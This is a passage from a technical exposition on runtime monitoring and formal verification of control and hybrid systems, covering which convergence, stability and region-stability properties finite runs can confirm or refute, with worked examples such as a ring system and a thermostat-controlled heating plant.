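Other remedies act on the signals or the gains. In a commentary published with Rohrs and colleagues' paper, Karl Johan Åström recommends monitoring excitation, meaning how much information the signals carry. When they carry too little, the controller can add small perturbations or stop adapting, following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data". *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, uses projection, which keeps the adaptive parameters inside a fixed boundary,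 and derives robustness to ignored dynamics for linear plants whose state can be measured. Anderson's *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (2005) describes the Rohrs example as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms, and explains how to prevent bursting. Anderson and Dehghani's later *Historical, generic and current challenges of adaptive control* describes both problems as understood, with mitigations available.

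The gains are also better to monitor than the output. "k_y never falls below −10" is a safety property, and in the simulation with the 8-radian disturbance, a finite run would refute it while the output still looked settled. But choosing the −10 threshold requires some knowledge of the dynamics that the design left out.

### Guesses that may change

So far, a monitor's verdict of "satisfied" or "violated" has been final. A monitor might do better if it guesses "yes" or "no" after every step and can revise its guess later. *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems* (Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, 2016) defines success for such guesses. A guessing rule *verifies a property in the limit* if, on every run, its guesses settle on "yes" exactly when the property holds. It *refutes* the property in the limit if, on every run, they settle on "no" exactly when the property fails. A rule that verifies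 a property in the limit may still guess "yes" infinitely often on a run where the property fails, as long as it also guesses "no" infinitely often.

This standard is much weaker than a final verdict. For example, no prefix confirms or refutes the property "return to the target again and again". But guessing "yes" when the cart is in the target and "no" when it is outside refutes this property in the limit. If the cart eventually stops returning, every later guess is "no", and otherwise "yes" keeps coming back. The same rule verifies in the limit that the cart eventually stays in the target, a property which the section on a heating system covers.

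Genin and Kelly (2017) state in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* that, in a metrizable space, a rule can verify a property in the limit exactly when the property is a countable union of closed sets. A space is metrizable if its topology comes from a distance. The space of trajectories is metrizable because we can define the distance between two trajectories as 1/n if they first differ at their nth state. Its closed sets are the safety properties, so a property of trajectories is verifiable in the limit if and only if it is a union of countably many safety properties.

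Both directions have short proofs for trajectories. Suppose P is the union of safety properties S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on. After each step, a rule can find the first property on the list that the prefix has not refuted. It outputs "yes" if this is the same property as one step earlier, and "no" if the property has changed or none is left. If the run lies in some Sᵢ, the search never moves past Sᵢ, so the property eventually stops changing and the output settles on "yes". If the run lies in none of them, each is eventually refuted, and the output is "no" infinitely often. Conversely, suppose some rule verifies P in the limit. For each k, "the rule outputs 'yes' at every step from k on" is a safety property, because a single "no" at step k or later refutes it. P is the union of these properties over all k.

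Convergence fails this test. Suppose a guessing rule verified convergence to 0 in the limit. An adversary who knows the rule can construct a run that defeats it:

- Hold the state at 1. A run that stays at 1 forever does not converge to 0, so the rule must eventually say "no".
- When it does, move the state to ½ and hold it there until the rule says "no" again. Then move to ⅓, and so on.

The rule must output "no" again at every stage, because holding the state at 1/k forever would also prevent convergence to 0. The complete run goes through 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, so it converges to 0. But the rule outputs "no" infinitely often, so its output never stays at "yes".

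Convergence is not refutable in the limit either. Suppose a rule settled on "no" exactly when a run does not converge to 0. The adversary holds the state at 0 until the rule outputs "yes", which must happen because a run that stays at 0 from some point on converges. The adversary then inserts a single 1, returns to 0 and waits for the next "yes". The resulting run contains infinitely many 1s, so it does not converge, yet the rule outputs "yes" infinitely often and so never settles on "no".

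The second run looks like bursting, with each quiet stretch lasting exactly until the guesser says "yes" again. If the rule is to say "yes" after 1,000 quiet steps, the next burst comes after 1,000 quiet steps. No real opponent has to watch the guesses, because once the rule is fixed, each of these runs is a particular sequence of states that someone could write down in advance.

The underlying reason is that convergence requires eventually staying inside every band. For one fixed band, "eventually stays inside" is a countable union of safety properties, one for each settling time. Convergence is the intersection of these unions over the bands ±1, ±½, ±⅓ and so on. The first adversary's run shows that this intersection is not a countable union of safety properties.

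Even where verification in the limit is possible, it may not help an engineer who has to approve a system today. The guesses eventually settle, but the observer generally cannot know whether they already have.

### What counts as monitorable

Whether convergence is "monitorable" depends on the definition, and researchers have not agreed on one. In *An Operational Guide to Monitorability with Applications to Regular Properties*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues arrange the definitions by what they require of a monitor. A monitor's verdicts must rest on a finite prefix and must be final, because a verdict that later events could overturn would be unreliable. The monitor must also be *sound*, meaning it never gives a wrong verdict. A monitor that never gives any verdict is sound, so the more useful definitions require more than soundness.

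| Guarantee | What a sound monitor must also do | Cart specification that meets this but no stronger guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Reach a verdict on every run | Reach the target within 10 steps |
| Partially complete | Report every violation, or report every satisfaction | Always stay in the box |
| Persistently informative | Always still be able to reach a verdict on some continuation | Always stay in the box and converge to the mark |
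| Informative | Reach a verdict on at least one run | Start in the box and converge to the mark |
| Sound only | Nothing | Converge to the mark |

A frequently cited definition by Pnueli and Zaks fits two rows because it can be read in two ways. On the first reading, a property is monitorable if a verdict is possible after some prefix, which matches "informative". On the second, which Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart also identified, a verdict must remain possible after every prefix, which matches "persistently informative". "Start in the box and converge to the mark" is monitorable only on the first reading. A cart that starts outside the box violates the property at once, but if the cart starts inside, no verdict is ever possible.

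"Always stay in the box and converge to the mark" is monitorable even on the stricter reading, since a cart still inside the box could always leave it. But the only violation a monitor can detect is the cart leaving the box. It would never reach a verdict on a cart that stays at 1 metre forever. So a combined specification can be monitorable even when a monitor can't check each of its parts.

*An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, the earlier conference version, proves that "event r occurs only finitely often" is not even informatively monitorable. As with convergence, every prefix has some continuations that satisfy the property and others that violate it, so a sound monitor cannot give a verdict on any run.

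The first row of the table assumes that every run is infinite. Aceto and colleagues also allow finite runs, because a real system may stall or deadlock. The empty run, in which nothing happens, then either satisfies or violates the property, so a complete monitor has to give its verdict immediately. Since the verdict is final, it covers every other run too. So the only properties with complete monitors are the one that every run satisfies and the one that no run satisfies.

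Without the demand for final verdicts, even convergence can count as monitorable. Henzinger and Saraç (2021), in *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring*, describe a definition by Falcone and colleagues that splits "undecided" into "currently true" and "currently false". Under it, every property of single runs is monitorable. This guarantees little for convergence. The two adversaries show that, however we assign the labels to prefixes, some converging run will keep getting the label "currently false", or some non-converging run will keep getting the label "currently true".

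### Estimating a number instead

Henzinger and Saraç propose monitors that estimate a number. Their main example is a server's maximal response time, the longest wait between a request and its acknowledgement. A monitor can track this with two counters, one to time the current request and one to store the longest wait so far. Its output never falls, so it is always a lower bound on the maximum. A monitor with finitely many states can count only up to some limit, but it can still be useful, and each extra state can raise the limit. An average response time can rise and fall throughout the run, so its current value is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

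In their framework, a monitor outputs a number after every prefix, and its estimate for the whole run is the upper or lower limit of these numbers. For convergence, a suitable quantity is the upper limit of |x(t)|, which is the smallest level that the error eventually stays below, to within an arbitrarily small margin. It is 0 exactly when the run converges to 0. A monitor that outputs the current |x(t)| meets their strictest definition for this quantity, because the upper limit of its outputs is correct on every run. But that limit again depends on the whole infinite run. At step 200 of the example with the growing part, the monitor outputs 0.000000008, while the correct value is infinite.

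Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*, study which claims about such a number a finite run can disprove. A finite run disproves the claim "the maximal response time is at most 5" as soon as one request has waited longer than that. No finite run can disprove a claim about the long-run average response time, because the average could still be any nonnegative value or infinity. The same is true of the upper limit of |x(t)|, since |x(t)| can still approach any level after any finite run.

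The settling time for a fixed band behaves like the maximal response time. Suppose a monitor outputs one more than the last step at which the error was outside ±0.01. In the example with the growing part, it outputs 44 from step 44 until step 1,620, when the error leaves the band again and the output jumps to 1,621. From then on, the output rises by one at every step. The earlier output of 44 was still a correct lower bound on the settling time, because the error was outside the band at step 43, but it would have been a mistake to read it as the settling time itself.

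## A motion on a ring that always converges but is not stable

A system can converge on every run and still hold a set point poorly, because it may travel far from it before returning. Asymptotic stability excludes this by adding a second requirement to convergence.

An *equilibrium* is a state that the system never leaves if it starts there. Let |x(t)| be the distance from the equilibrium at time t. Tan and Platzer (2020), in *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations*, give the standard definitions:

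- The equilibrium is *stable* if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that every trajectory with |x(0)| < δ satisfies |x(t)| < ε at all later times.
- It is *attractive* if there is a δ > 0 such that every trajectory with |x(0)| < δ converges to it.
- It is *asymptotically stable* if it is both stable and attractive.

In the first definition, someone names a tolerance ε, however small, and the engineer must answer with a starting distance δ that guarantees it.

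No single trajectory can violate this requirement. If a trajectory starts 0.01 from the equilibrium and later goes farther than ε from it, the engineer can choose δ = 0.005, and the definition no longer applies to that trajectory. A violation requires an infinite sequence of trajectories whose starting points approach the equilibrium and that all go beyond the same ε.

### Once round the ring

Such a family exists in a simple system in the plane. Let r be the distance from the centre and θ the angle, and let the state move according to

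- r' = r(1 − r)
- θ' = sin²(θ/2)

where the prime marks the rate of change. The distance r grows when it is between 0 and 1 and falls when it is above 1, so every trajectory that does not start at the centre approaches the ring of radius 1. The angle never decreases, and it stands still only at θ = 0. The point E on the ring at θ = 0 is therefore an equilibrium. A state with any other angle turns until θ approaches 2π, which is the same direction as 0. Every trajectory except the one that stays at the centre thus converges to E, and E is attractive.

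But a state that starts on the ring just past E has to go all the way round to get back. The cotangent of θ/2 shows how long this takes. Its rate of change is −θ'/(2 sin²(θ/2)), which equals −1/2 everywhere, so

cot(θ/2) = cot(θ₀/2) − t/2

where θ₀ is the starting angle. The far side of the ring is at θ = π, where the cotangent is 0. The state gets there at time 2·cot(θ₀/2), or about 4/θ₀ for a small starting angle.

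| Starting angle (radians) | More than ½ from E at time | Far side | Within ½ of E again | Within 0.01 of E again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32 | 40 | 48 | 440 |
| 0.01 | 392 | 400 | 408 | 800 |
| 0.001 | 3,992 | 4,000 | 4,008 | 4,400 |

Starting closer to E delays the excursion but does not make it smaller. Every state that starts just past E on the ring reaches the far side, two units away, so no δ works for ε = ½, and E is not stable. A test can easily miss this, since the state that started at 0.01 radians has only reached 0.04 after 300 time units.

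The excursion matters in practice because disturbances can restart it. Suppose the state has gone round to 0.01 radians short of E. A nudge of 0.02 radians carries it past E and sends it on another lap. If such nudges keep coming, the state keeps going round, even though every undisturbed trajectory converges.

Reed College's *Math 322 Homework 10* includes a close variant of this system, with r' = r(1 − r²) and an angle that turns twice as fast. Students must show that the equilibrium is "asymptotically stable but not stable". That is a contradiction under the definitions above, but in the exercise "asymptotically stable" means only convergence.

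An equilibrium can also be stable without being attractive. In Tan and Platzer's linear model of a hanging pendulum without friction, a small push causes a small swing that continues forever with the same amplitude.

### Vinograd's system

The ring has a second equilibrium at its centre, which might seem to be what makes the example work. The classical example, by Vinograd (1957), in *Inapplicability of the method of characteristic exponents*, does without one. Course material from the University of Illinois plots the formula usually credited to him:

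- x' = (x²(y − x) + y⁵)/D
- y' = y²(y − 2x)/D

where D = (x² + y²)(1 + (x² + y²)²). Every trajectory in the plane converges to the origin, yet some that start arbitrarily close to it first swing out to a fixed distance. Vinograd's example was not the first. Mureşan (2001), in *Global Attractivity Without Stability for Liénard Type Systems*, credits that to Krasovskii in 1953, and gives general conditions under which the same thing happens in a class of equations that includes oscillators whose damping depends on their position.

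An *orbit* is the full path of a trajectory, followed backward as well as forward in time. Espín Buendía and Jiménez López (2018), in *A topological classification of plane polynomial systems*, show that an equilibrium that attracts the whole plane is stable exactly when no other orbit both comes out of it and returns to it. Such an orbit rules out stability because any point on it lies at some distance d from the equilibrium, and the orbit comes as close to the equilibrium as we like when followed backward from that point. Trajectories can therefore start as close to the equilibrium as we like and still reach distance d. On the ring, this orbit is the whole ring except E.

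Espín Buendía and Jiménez López explain that an equilibrium that attracts the whole plane is stable if the right-hand sides of the equations are polynomials of degree at most two. With polynomials of higher degree it can be unstable, and they construct what is, to their knowledge, the first explicit example.

### What a set of runs can settle

For fixed ε and δ, the claim "every trajectory that starts within δ of E stays within ε of it" is a safety property. The run from 0.01 radians refutes it for ε = ½ and every δ above 0.01 at about time 392, when the state gets more than ½ away from E. The run from 0.001 radians lowers this limit on δ to 0.001, and runs that start closer to E lower it further. Refuting stability requires ruling out every positive δ, but each run rules out only those larger than its starting distance.

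A finite set of finite runs therefore cannot refute stability, and it can't confirm it either. Suppose an engineer has recorded the runs from 0.01 and 0.001 radians up to time 8,000. Neither has come within 0.0005 of E, so the records contain no information about the motion inside that small disc. Two other systems fit them equally well:

- In one, the motion follows the ring equations outside the disc and changes smoothly inside it, until within 0.0002 of E every state moves straight toward E. This equilibrium is stable.
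- In the other, every state within 0.0002 of E except E itself moves straight away from it. This equilibrium is unstable.

More runs, closer starts and longer recordings only shrink the disc. If the equations are smooth, a trajectory that starts away from an equilibrium cannot reach it in finite time, so finitely many finite runs always leave some disc unexplored. An engineer who knows the form of the equations can sometimes rule out one of the two alternatives, because the motion outside the disc then constrains the motion inside.

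Even testing every direction would not prove stability. Bondarev (2025), in *Examples of differential systems with contrasting combinations of radial stability and instability*, proves that a system can be stable along every ray from the equilibrium without being stable. For some ε, each direction then has its own safe starting distance, but these distances have no positive lower bound, so no single δ works for all directions.

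### Always, and eventually always

Tan and Platzer write these definitions in *differential dynamic logic*, a formal language for proving statements about differential equations. It has one operator for "at all times along the trajectory" and one for "at some time along the trajectory". In words, their two formulas are:

- Stability: for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, from every start within δ, the state is *always* within ε.
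- Attractivity: there is a δ > 0 such that, from every start within δ and for every ε > 0, the state is *eventually always* within ε.

Stability thus requires that, for every ε, a safety property holds for some δ. The proof method from the docking example still applies to this property. The equilibrium is stable if, for every ε, there is an invariant set that lies within ε of it and contains all states within some δ of it. A single Lyapunov function provides all these sets. On the ring, no such sets exist for small ε, because any invariant set that contains a disc around E, however small, must contain the whole ring.

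Attractivity is harder to prove directly because, for every ε > 0, the state must eventually come within ε of the equilibrium and stay there. Tan and Platzer prove a corollary that removes this difficulty when the equilibrium is stable. A trajectory then converges to the equilibrium exactly when it comes arbitrarily close to it.

For any ε, stability gives a δ such that every trajectory starting within δ stays within ε. If our trajectory comes within δ at some moment, we can treat that moment as a new start, so the trajectory stays within ε from then on. This works for every ε, so the trajectory converges.

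Without stability, coming arbitrarily close is not enough. Change the ring equations to

- r' = r(1 − r)³
- θ' = sin²(θ/2) + (1 − r)²

and start at r = 2. The state still approaches the ring, but so slowly that (1 − r)² shrinks only about as fast as 1/(2t). The angle gains at least this much per unit of time, and these gains add up without limit, so the state circles forever. On each lap it passes closer to E than before, and then it crosses to the far side again.

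The corollary also changes what a finite run can confirm. If a proof shows that δ works for ε, a run that comes within δ confirms that the state will stay within ε from then on. If the proof also gives a region from which every trajectory converges, a run that enters that region confirms convergence.

### Languages for claims about several runs

A set of allowed trajectories cannot express stability, because any trajectory that starts away from the equilibrium can belong to a stable system. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a *hyperproperty* as a set of sets of trajectories, so it specifies which whole systems are allowed. One of the paper's examples is a limit on the mean response time over all runs of a server, where a slow run is acceptable if enough other runs are fast.

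They also extend the idea of a bad prefix to sets of runs. Their observer may restart the system at any time, and so collects a finite set of finite runs. A hyperproperty is a *safety hyperproperty* if every violation shows up in some such set, and adding more runs or recording the same runs for longer cannot undo the violation. If k runs are always enough to show a violation, they call it *k-safety*.

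Refuting a claim that compares two moving states takes two runs. On the ring, one state starts 0.01 radians before E and another starts 0.01 radians after it. At time 400, the first is still near E and the second is on the far side. Together, but not alone, these runs refute the claim "two trajectories that start within 0.03 of each other always stay within ½ of each other". Clarkson and Schneider prove that k-safety reduces to ordinary safety for k copies of the system running side by side. For this claim, that means treating the two positions as a single state and looking for an invariant set of pairs. Refuting stability of an equilibrium for fixed ε and δ takes only one recorded run, because the comparison trajectory stays at the equilibrium and is known in advance.

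The motion on the ring is not stable, but no finite set of its finite runs is enough to show this. Stability, stated with all its quantifiers, is therefore not a safety hyperproperty, and so not k-safety for any k. Among systems in which E is an equilibrium, it behaves like what Clarkson and Schneider call a *liveness hyperproperty*, since every finite set of finite runs is also consistent with some stable system.

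As with safety hyperproperties, though, removing trajectories from a system cannot destroy stability. A stability proof for a model therefore covers the real system too, if the model allows every trajectory of the real system. Some other hyperproperties can be destroyed by removing trajectories. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a system outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, chosen arbitrarily, so its possible outputs do not depend on the secret. If we remove behaviours until the system always outputs the secret bit, its possible outputs depend on the secret.

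Several logics can express such claims. Finkbeiner's survey, *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025), lists robustness among the requirements that no one can judge from individual runs. HyperLTL, introduced by Micinski, Rabe, Sánchez and others (2014), adds "for all runs" and "for some run" to a standard logic for sequences of discrete states. HyperSTL, introduced by Nguyen, Kapinski and colleagues in *Hyperproperties of real-valued signals* (2017), does the same for signals with real values, such as positions and angles. It can state the claim about two trajectories directly: for all runs p and q, if they start within 0.03 of each other, their distance is always below ½.

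The full definition of stability is less direct, because it quantifies over the numbers ε and δ as well as over runs. Runs can stand in for these numbers if each run is given a constant signal s that records how far from the equilibrium it started. Stability then means that for every run p with s(p) > 0, there is a run q with s(q) > 0 such that every run starting closer than s(q) to the equilibrium always stays within s(p) of it. Here s(p) serves as ε and s(q) as δ, which works because for every distance there is a run that starts there.

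This formula alternates between "for every run" and "there is a run", so it is harder to check than the claim about two trajectories. *Task and Motion Planning of Dynamic Systems* (2025) proposes a method for HyperSTL formulas with several such alternations, for discrete-time systems. The method searches a model of the system for counterexamples and does not rely on recorded runs. The case studies plan motions that keep a secret or avoid ambiguity, and do not include stability.

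## A heating system that must end up in a temperature band

Stability and attractivity refer to an equilibrium, but a room with a thermostat has none. The room warms while the heater is on and cools while it is off, so its temperature keeps rising and falling. The occupants want the temperature to end up between two limits and stay there.

In 2006, Podelski and Wagner, in *Model Checking of Hybrid Systems*, described a heating plant that should end up between 20 and 25 degrees. The heater's internal engine may overheat, in which case the heater has to pause even if the plant is still cold. The model is a *hybrid system*, which combines continuous motion with switches between modes. Let p be the temperature of the plant and e that of the engine:

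- Heater off: p' = −p and e' = −3e. The controller may switch the heater on once p ≤ 21 and e ≤ 55, and must do so before p is below 20 with e below 50.
- Heater on: p' = 100 − p and e' = 2(150 − e). The controller may switch the heater off once p ≥ 24 or e ≥ 75, and must do so before p exceeds 25 or e exceeds 80.

Suppose time is measured in hours, the plant starts at 12 degrees with the heater on, and the controller switches as soon as it is allowed to.

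| Minute | Plant | Engine | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 55 | – |
| 7.1 | 21.8 | 75 | off, because the engine is hot |
| 13.3 | 19.7 | 55 | on |
| 16.6 | 24.0 | 65 | off, because the plant is warm |
| 24.6 | 21.0 | 44 | on |

The plant enters the band at minute 5.7, drops out at minute 12.3, and returns at minute 13.5, after which it never leaves. While the heater is off, the engine temperature e stays proportional to p³, where p is the plant temperature. If the heater switches off with the plant at 24 degrees or more, the engine is at most 80 degrees, so it has cooled to 53.6 or less when the plant reaches 21. The controller may then switch the heater on, and must do so by the time the plant reaches 20 degrees, when the engine is below 47. Heating the plant back up to 24 or 25 degrees keeps the engine below 64, so the engine does not interrupt the heater again, and the cycle repeats.

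Someone who knows the equations can therefore confirm at minute 16.6 that the plant will stay in the band, but the temperature record alone is not enough to confirm this.

### Eventually always in the band

Podelski and Wagner call a system stable with respect to a region if every trajectory has a time t₀ from which it stays in the region. They later named this property *region stability*. In temporal logic it is FG, "eventually always". Before t₀, a trajectory may stray any distance from the region and may enter and leave it any number of times.

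They note that asymptotic stability at a point is equivalent to region stability for every interval around that point. Region stability for every such interval does imply convergence to the point, but it doesn't imply Lyapunov stability, as the ring in the previous section shows.

In *Abstraction Refinement for Stability*, Duggirala and Mitra list other names for the property, including practical stability and, in distributed computing, self-stabilization. Their own definition is stricter because it also requires the system to stay in the region once it enters. The heating plant fails this definition at minute 12.3, when it leaves the temperature band.

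An observer who knows nothing about the plant cannot confirm or refute region stability from any prefix. But as with the cart that must eventually stay in the target, the observer can verify it in the limit by guessing "yes" whenever the temperature is inside the band and "no" whenever it is outside. For the run in the table, the guess changes to "yes" at minute 5.7, to "no" at minute 12.3 and to "yes" for good at minute 13.5.

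Even complete knowledge of the system may not be enough to confirm that a run has settled. Podelski and Wagner give an example that carries over to a plant with a window. Suppose someone may open the window once, at any time or never, and the plant always recovers. Every run ends up in the band for good. But in a run where the window stays closed forever, someone could still open it at any moment, so it is never certain that the temperature will stay in the band.

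### A proof from pairs of states

Programs that compute reachable states can prove that a system avoids an unsafe region, but region stability is not a claim of this form. Podelski and Wagner adapt these programs by applying them to pairs of states:

1. Double every variable. Two copies of the system run together until, just after a switch, one copy freezes while the other continues. Each reachable state of the doubled system is then a pair made of an earlier and a later state of the same run.
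2. Compute the reachable pairs. A program called PHAVer encloses them in finitely many sets, each described by linear inequalities. The sets may include pairs that never occur.
3. For each set of pairs within one mode, show that it allows no infinite chain of states outside the band, with consecutive states at least some time δ apart. A quantity that falls from each state to the next, and cannot fall forever, is enough. For one of the heating plant's sets, a program called RankFinder returned the plant temperature itself.
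4. Check that no pair starts in the band and ends outside it.

Steps 1 to 3 show that every run reaches the band, and step 4 shows that it stays there.

The method covers all pairs of states because checking only consecutive steps can miss an endless cycle. Suppose the plant warmed from 18 to 19 degrees, cooled back to 18, and repeated this forever. Neither kind of step can form an infinite chain by itself, because a step from 18 to 19 cannot directly follow another such step, and the same is true of a step from 19 to 18. But the pair made of one visit to 18 and the next must also belong to one of the sets, which then allows an infinite chain.

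The proof that step 3 is sufficient uses Ramsey's theorem. Suppose some run never reaches the band, and take one state from it every δ. Infinitely many of these states share a mode, and every pair of them belongs to one of the finitely many sets. The theorem then gives infinitely many of these states whose pairs all belong to the same set. They form an infinite chain, which step 3 rules out.

The program outputs "yes" or "don't know". Podelski and Wagner give three reasons why it may output "don't know" for a stable system: the computed sets may be too large, the search for a falling quantity may fail, and step 4 requires more than region stability. A lightly damped pendulum, for example, swings through a narrow region many times before it settles there.

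Podelski and Wagner's own heating plant has the same problem. In the table, the plant is at 21.8 degrees when the heater switches off and at 19.7 just before it switches on again. This pair of temperatures starts in the band and ends outside it, so step 4 must fail if the plant may start at 12 degrees. They report that they ran the steps of the method on this plant, but they do not give the result.

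Podelski and Wagner (2007), in *A Method and a Tool for Automatic Verification of Region Stability*, removed this restriction. A run that never stays in the band for good may end in a single stretch outside it on which the temperature only rises or only falls. Otherwise, it turns round outside the band again and again, either smoothly or because the mode switches. Proving stability therefore only requires showing that three kinds of sequences outside the band must end: states on one rising or falling stretch, smooth turning points, and states just after a switch. Podelski and Wagner prove that these conditions hold exactly when the system is region stable, but the program that checks them can still return "don't know".

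It proved region stability for all eight examples, in 0.2 to 16.5 seconds each. The proof for a heater with an engine like the one above, but with a band from 65 to 82 degrees, took 1.9 seconds. The proof for a train braking system, previously an open challenge problem in a German research project, took 2.6 seconds.

Another example is a water tank that loses 12 units per second for 8 seconds while its pipe is open, then gains 8 units per second for 10 seconds while the pipe is closed. Each cycle removes 16 units, so the tank eventually drains however full it starts. A fuller tank takes longer, so no single deadline holds for every starting volume. Region stability requires only that the time outside the region is finite on each run.

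In a related approach, Duggirala and Mitra remove the target region from the model and show that no run of the remaining model can last forever. Their method assumes a limit on the average rate of switching.

### Newer tools and their results

More recent tools treat region stability as one of many properties that temporal logic can express. *Deriving Liveness Properties of Hybrid Systems from Reachable Sets and Lyapunov-like Certificates* (Battista and Tonetta, 2025) presents one such method. It collects facts about the continuous motion, then uses a program for finite systems to do the rest of the analysis.

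Some facts come from certificates that hold only in certain modes. For example, a Lyapunov-like function tends to 0 as long as the system stays in the modes it covers. If the function is always above 0.0001 in some region, the system must eventually leave that region for good or leave those modes. Other facts, such as "from here, the car gets past the obstacle without touching it", come from computing which states the system can reach within a fixed time. The method turns each fact into a formula and builds a finite model of the modes and regions. A model checker then tries to prove the property for every run of the finite model that satisfies the formulas. If it succeeds, the property holds for the original system, and otherwise the answer is "unknown".

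In *VeriLHyS* (2026), Battista, Tonetta and Zampedri turned this method into a fully automatic tool. The two papers describe their computers in the same terms, so the running times are roughly comparable.

| Benchmark | Property | Battista and Tonetta | Battista and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a two-lane road | Overtake every obstacle without hitting it | 6.0 min | 2.5 min |
| Chain of seven choices | End up near a target and stay there | 9.8 min | 25.7 min |
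| Object crossing 25 cells | Return to a small region again and again | 4.3 h | 6.8 h |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | End up in the final mode and stay there | – | 11–18 s |
| Nonlinear control with several modes | Avoid an obstacle if modes change in order | unknown | unknown |

The proof for the object crossing 25 cells also needed 14 regions chosen by hand. The spacecraft result is about the controller's mode, so it does not by itself bound the distance between the two craft.

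Battista and colleagues say they proved all the listed properties in at least one configuration, but their detailed results contain no successful run of the tool for the obstacle property in the last row. Battista and Tonetta explain the earlier failure by noting that the computed reachable sets are much more complex for the nonlinear motion, which makes it hard to show that the system's runs miss the obstacle. The 2026 paper concentrates on successful cases, so its benchmarks do not show how often the tool would succeed on a new system. The largest benchmark has ten variables, and none of the benchmarks contains a neural network.

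These proofs don't give a time by which the system will have settled. Battista and Tonetta leave properties with explicit time limits to future work and suggest using the rate at which Lyapunov functions decay.

### Adding a deadline

Staying in the band from minute 30 onwards is a safety property, like the oil drill's requirement with its deadline T. If the requirement also ends, say at minute 90, a record up to minute 90 shows whether the system met it. The run in the table satisfies both versions.

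With a deadline, a finite run can also expose a heater stuck at 12 degrees, which no finite run can do under region stability alone. But someone has to choose the deadline. A plant that starts at 50 degrees takes 42 minutes to cool to 25, so a 30-minute deadline would reject it even though it behaves correctly. From 100 degrees, cooling takes 83 minutes. A one-day deadline would allow for both, but a stuck heater would then go unreported until the next day.

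A reasonable deadline depends on where the plant can start. Suppose the plant starts between 0 and 50 degrees, with the engine between 0 and 80. From a cold start, the engine can pause the warming only a few times, for less than ten minutes each. Under the equations, every run settles permanently in the band within an hour. Without the equations, an engineer might add a margin to the longest recorded settling time. But each recorded settling time is only a lower bound, and the records may not include the worst starting state.

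*Signal temporal logic* writes such requirements as formulas, by attaching time intervals to "always" and "eventually". The requirement for minutes 30 to 90 becomes

always[30, 90] (20 ≤ p ≤ 25)

The logic can also assign a margin to each run. From minute 30 on, the plant in the table moves between 21 and 24 degrees, so it satisfies the formula with a margin of 1 degree. A negative margin means the run violates the formula.

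Industrial settling requirements often set a new deadline after each change in input. For example, the powertrain control benchmark by Jin and colleagues (2014) includes such a requirement for the air-fuel mixture in an engine. In outline, after a sudden step in the throttle, the error in the mixture must enter a narrow band within a set time and stay there until the next step. A falsification program can test this by simulating many throttle inputs and searching for the lowest margin by which the requirement is met. A negative margin shows that the simulated model violates the requirement, but failing to find one does not prove that the model always meets it.

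A restarting clock can also leave a requirement untested. Suppose the plant must be in the band from 30 minutes after each door opening until the next one. If someone opens the door every 20 minutes, the plant satisfies this requirement at any temperature, even if the heater is broken.

### Exponential bounds

An exponential bound sets a deadline for every band at once, instead of for just one. Suppose the error x(t) must satisfy |x(t)| ≤ 2e^(−0.5t) at all times. This bound implies convergence to 0, but unlike convergence, it is a safety property. An error of 0.3 at t = 4 violates it, because the bound at that time is about 0.27.

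The result depends on fixing the constants. Write the bound as Ce^(−λt), where C is its starting height and λ its rate of decay.

| What the requirement fixes | Refutable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| C = 2 and λ = 0.5 | yes | Any error above the curve refutes it |
| λ = 0.5, with any C allowed | no | A larger C fits any prefix |
| C = 2, with any λ > 0 allowed | no | An error that stays at 1 forever violates it, but a small enough λ fits every prefix |
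| C at most 10 and λ at least 0.1 | yes | Any error above 10e^(−0.1t) refutes it |

If λ stays at 0.5, the error of 0.3 at t = 4 only raises the smallest possible C from 2 to about 2.2. If both constants are unrestricted, no finite record can refute the claim that the error decays exponentially. The last row shows that limits on both constants are enough to make the claim refutable, even without exact values, because the limits determine the loosest curve allowed.

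Exponential decay with unknown constants is easier to monitor than convergence. If the error is at most Ce^(−λt) for some C and λ, it is also at most ne^(−t/n) for any large enough whole number n. The claim is therefore a countable union of safety properties, one for each n, so it is verifiable in the limit. Convergence is not verifiable in this sense, and the adversary who defeats every rule for it relies on errors that may approach 0 more slowly than any exponential.

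Measurement error limits which violations of an exponential bound a monitor can detect. Suppose the sensor is accurate to within 0.01. A reading then proves a violation only if it exceeds the bound by more than 0.01. Because the sensor may read 0.01 too low, the monitor is certain to detect a violation only if the true error exceeds the bound by more than 0.02. The bound 2e^(−0.5t) drops below 0.01 at about t = 10.6. If the true error stays at 0.01 from then on, it violates the bound at every later time, but the sensor may read 0 throughout.

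At late times, therefore, the sensor readings can show little more than whether the error stays within about 0.02 of zero. Testing the exponential bound then amounts to testing whether the error enters a band by a deadline and stays there. This calculation assumes that the measurement error has a fixed limit. Random noise without such a limit needs the statistical methods of a later section.

### Whether finite lifetimes make deadlines enough

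No heater runs forever, so engineers should arguably drop limits and require only deadlines. If the owner will scrap the plant after 20 years, the requirement "in the band from the end of the first hour until the end of year 20" covers its whole life. A finite record can confirm or refute this requirement. It is also closer to what the owner needs than region stability, which allows the plant to spend all 20 years outside the band.

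Confirmation comes only on the day the owner scraps the plant, but whoever approves it at the start may have just a week of test data. Those data are as little evidence about year 15 as about the infinite future. A shorter test horizon gives an earlier answer, but only about that shorter period. For example, the error with the hidden growing part, from the section on adaptive control, would meet a requirement to stay within ±0.01 from step 44 to step 1,000 but leave that band later.

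Approving the plant in advance requires a proof, and a proof for all time may be easier than one for 20 years. At the pace in the table, the heater would go through about a million cycles in 20 years. The argument about the engine's temperature covers every cycle at once, so there is no need to calculate them one by one. Because this argument doesn't depend on the 20-year limit, it proves that the plant stays in the band forever.

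The owner also needs proof that the plant will settle within a useful time, not just eventually. The docking certificate, for example, guaranteed arrival only by a deadline that could be years away. For the heating plant, the calculation for the first hour gives the deadline, and the argument about the engine shows that the plant stays in the band afterwards.

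## Deciding stability from a few measurements when the kind of system is known

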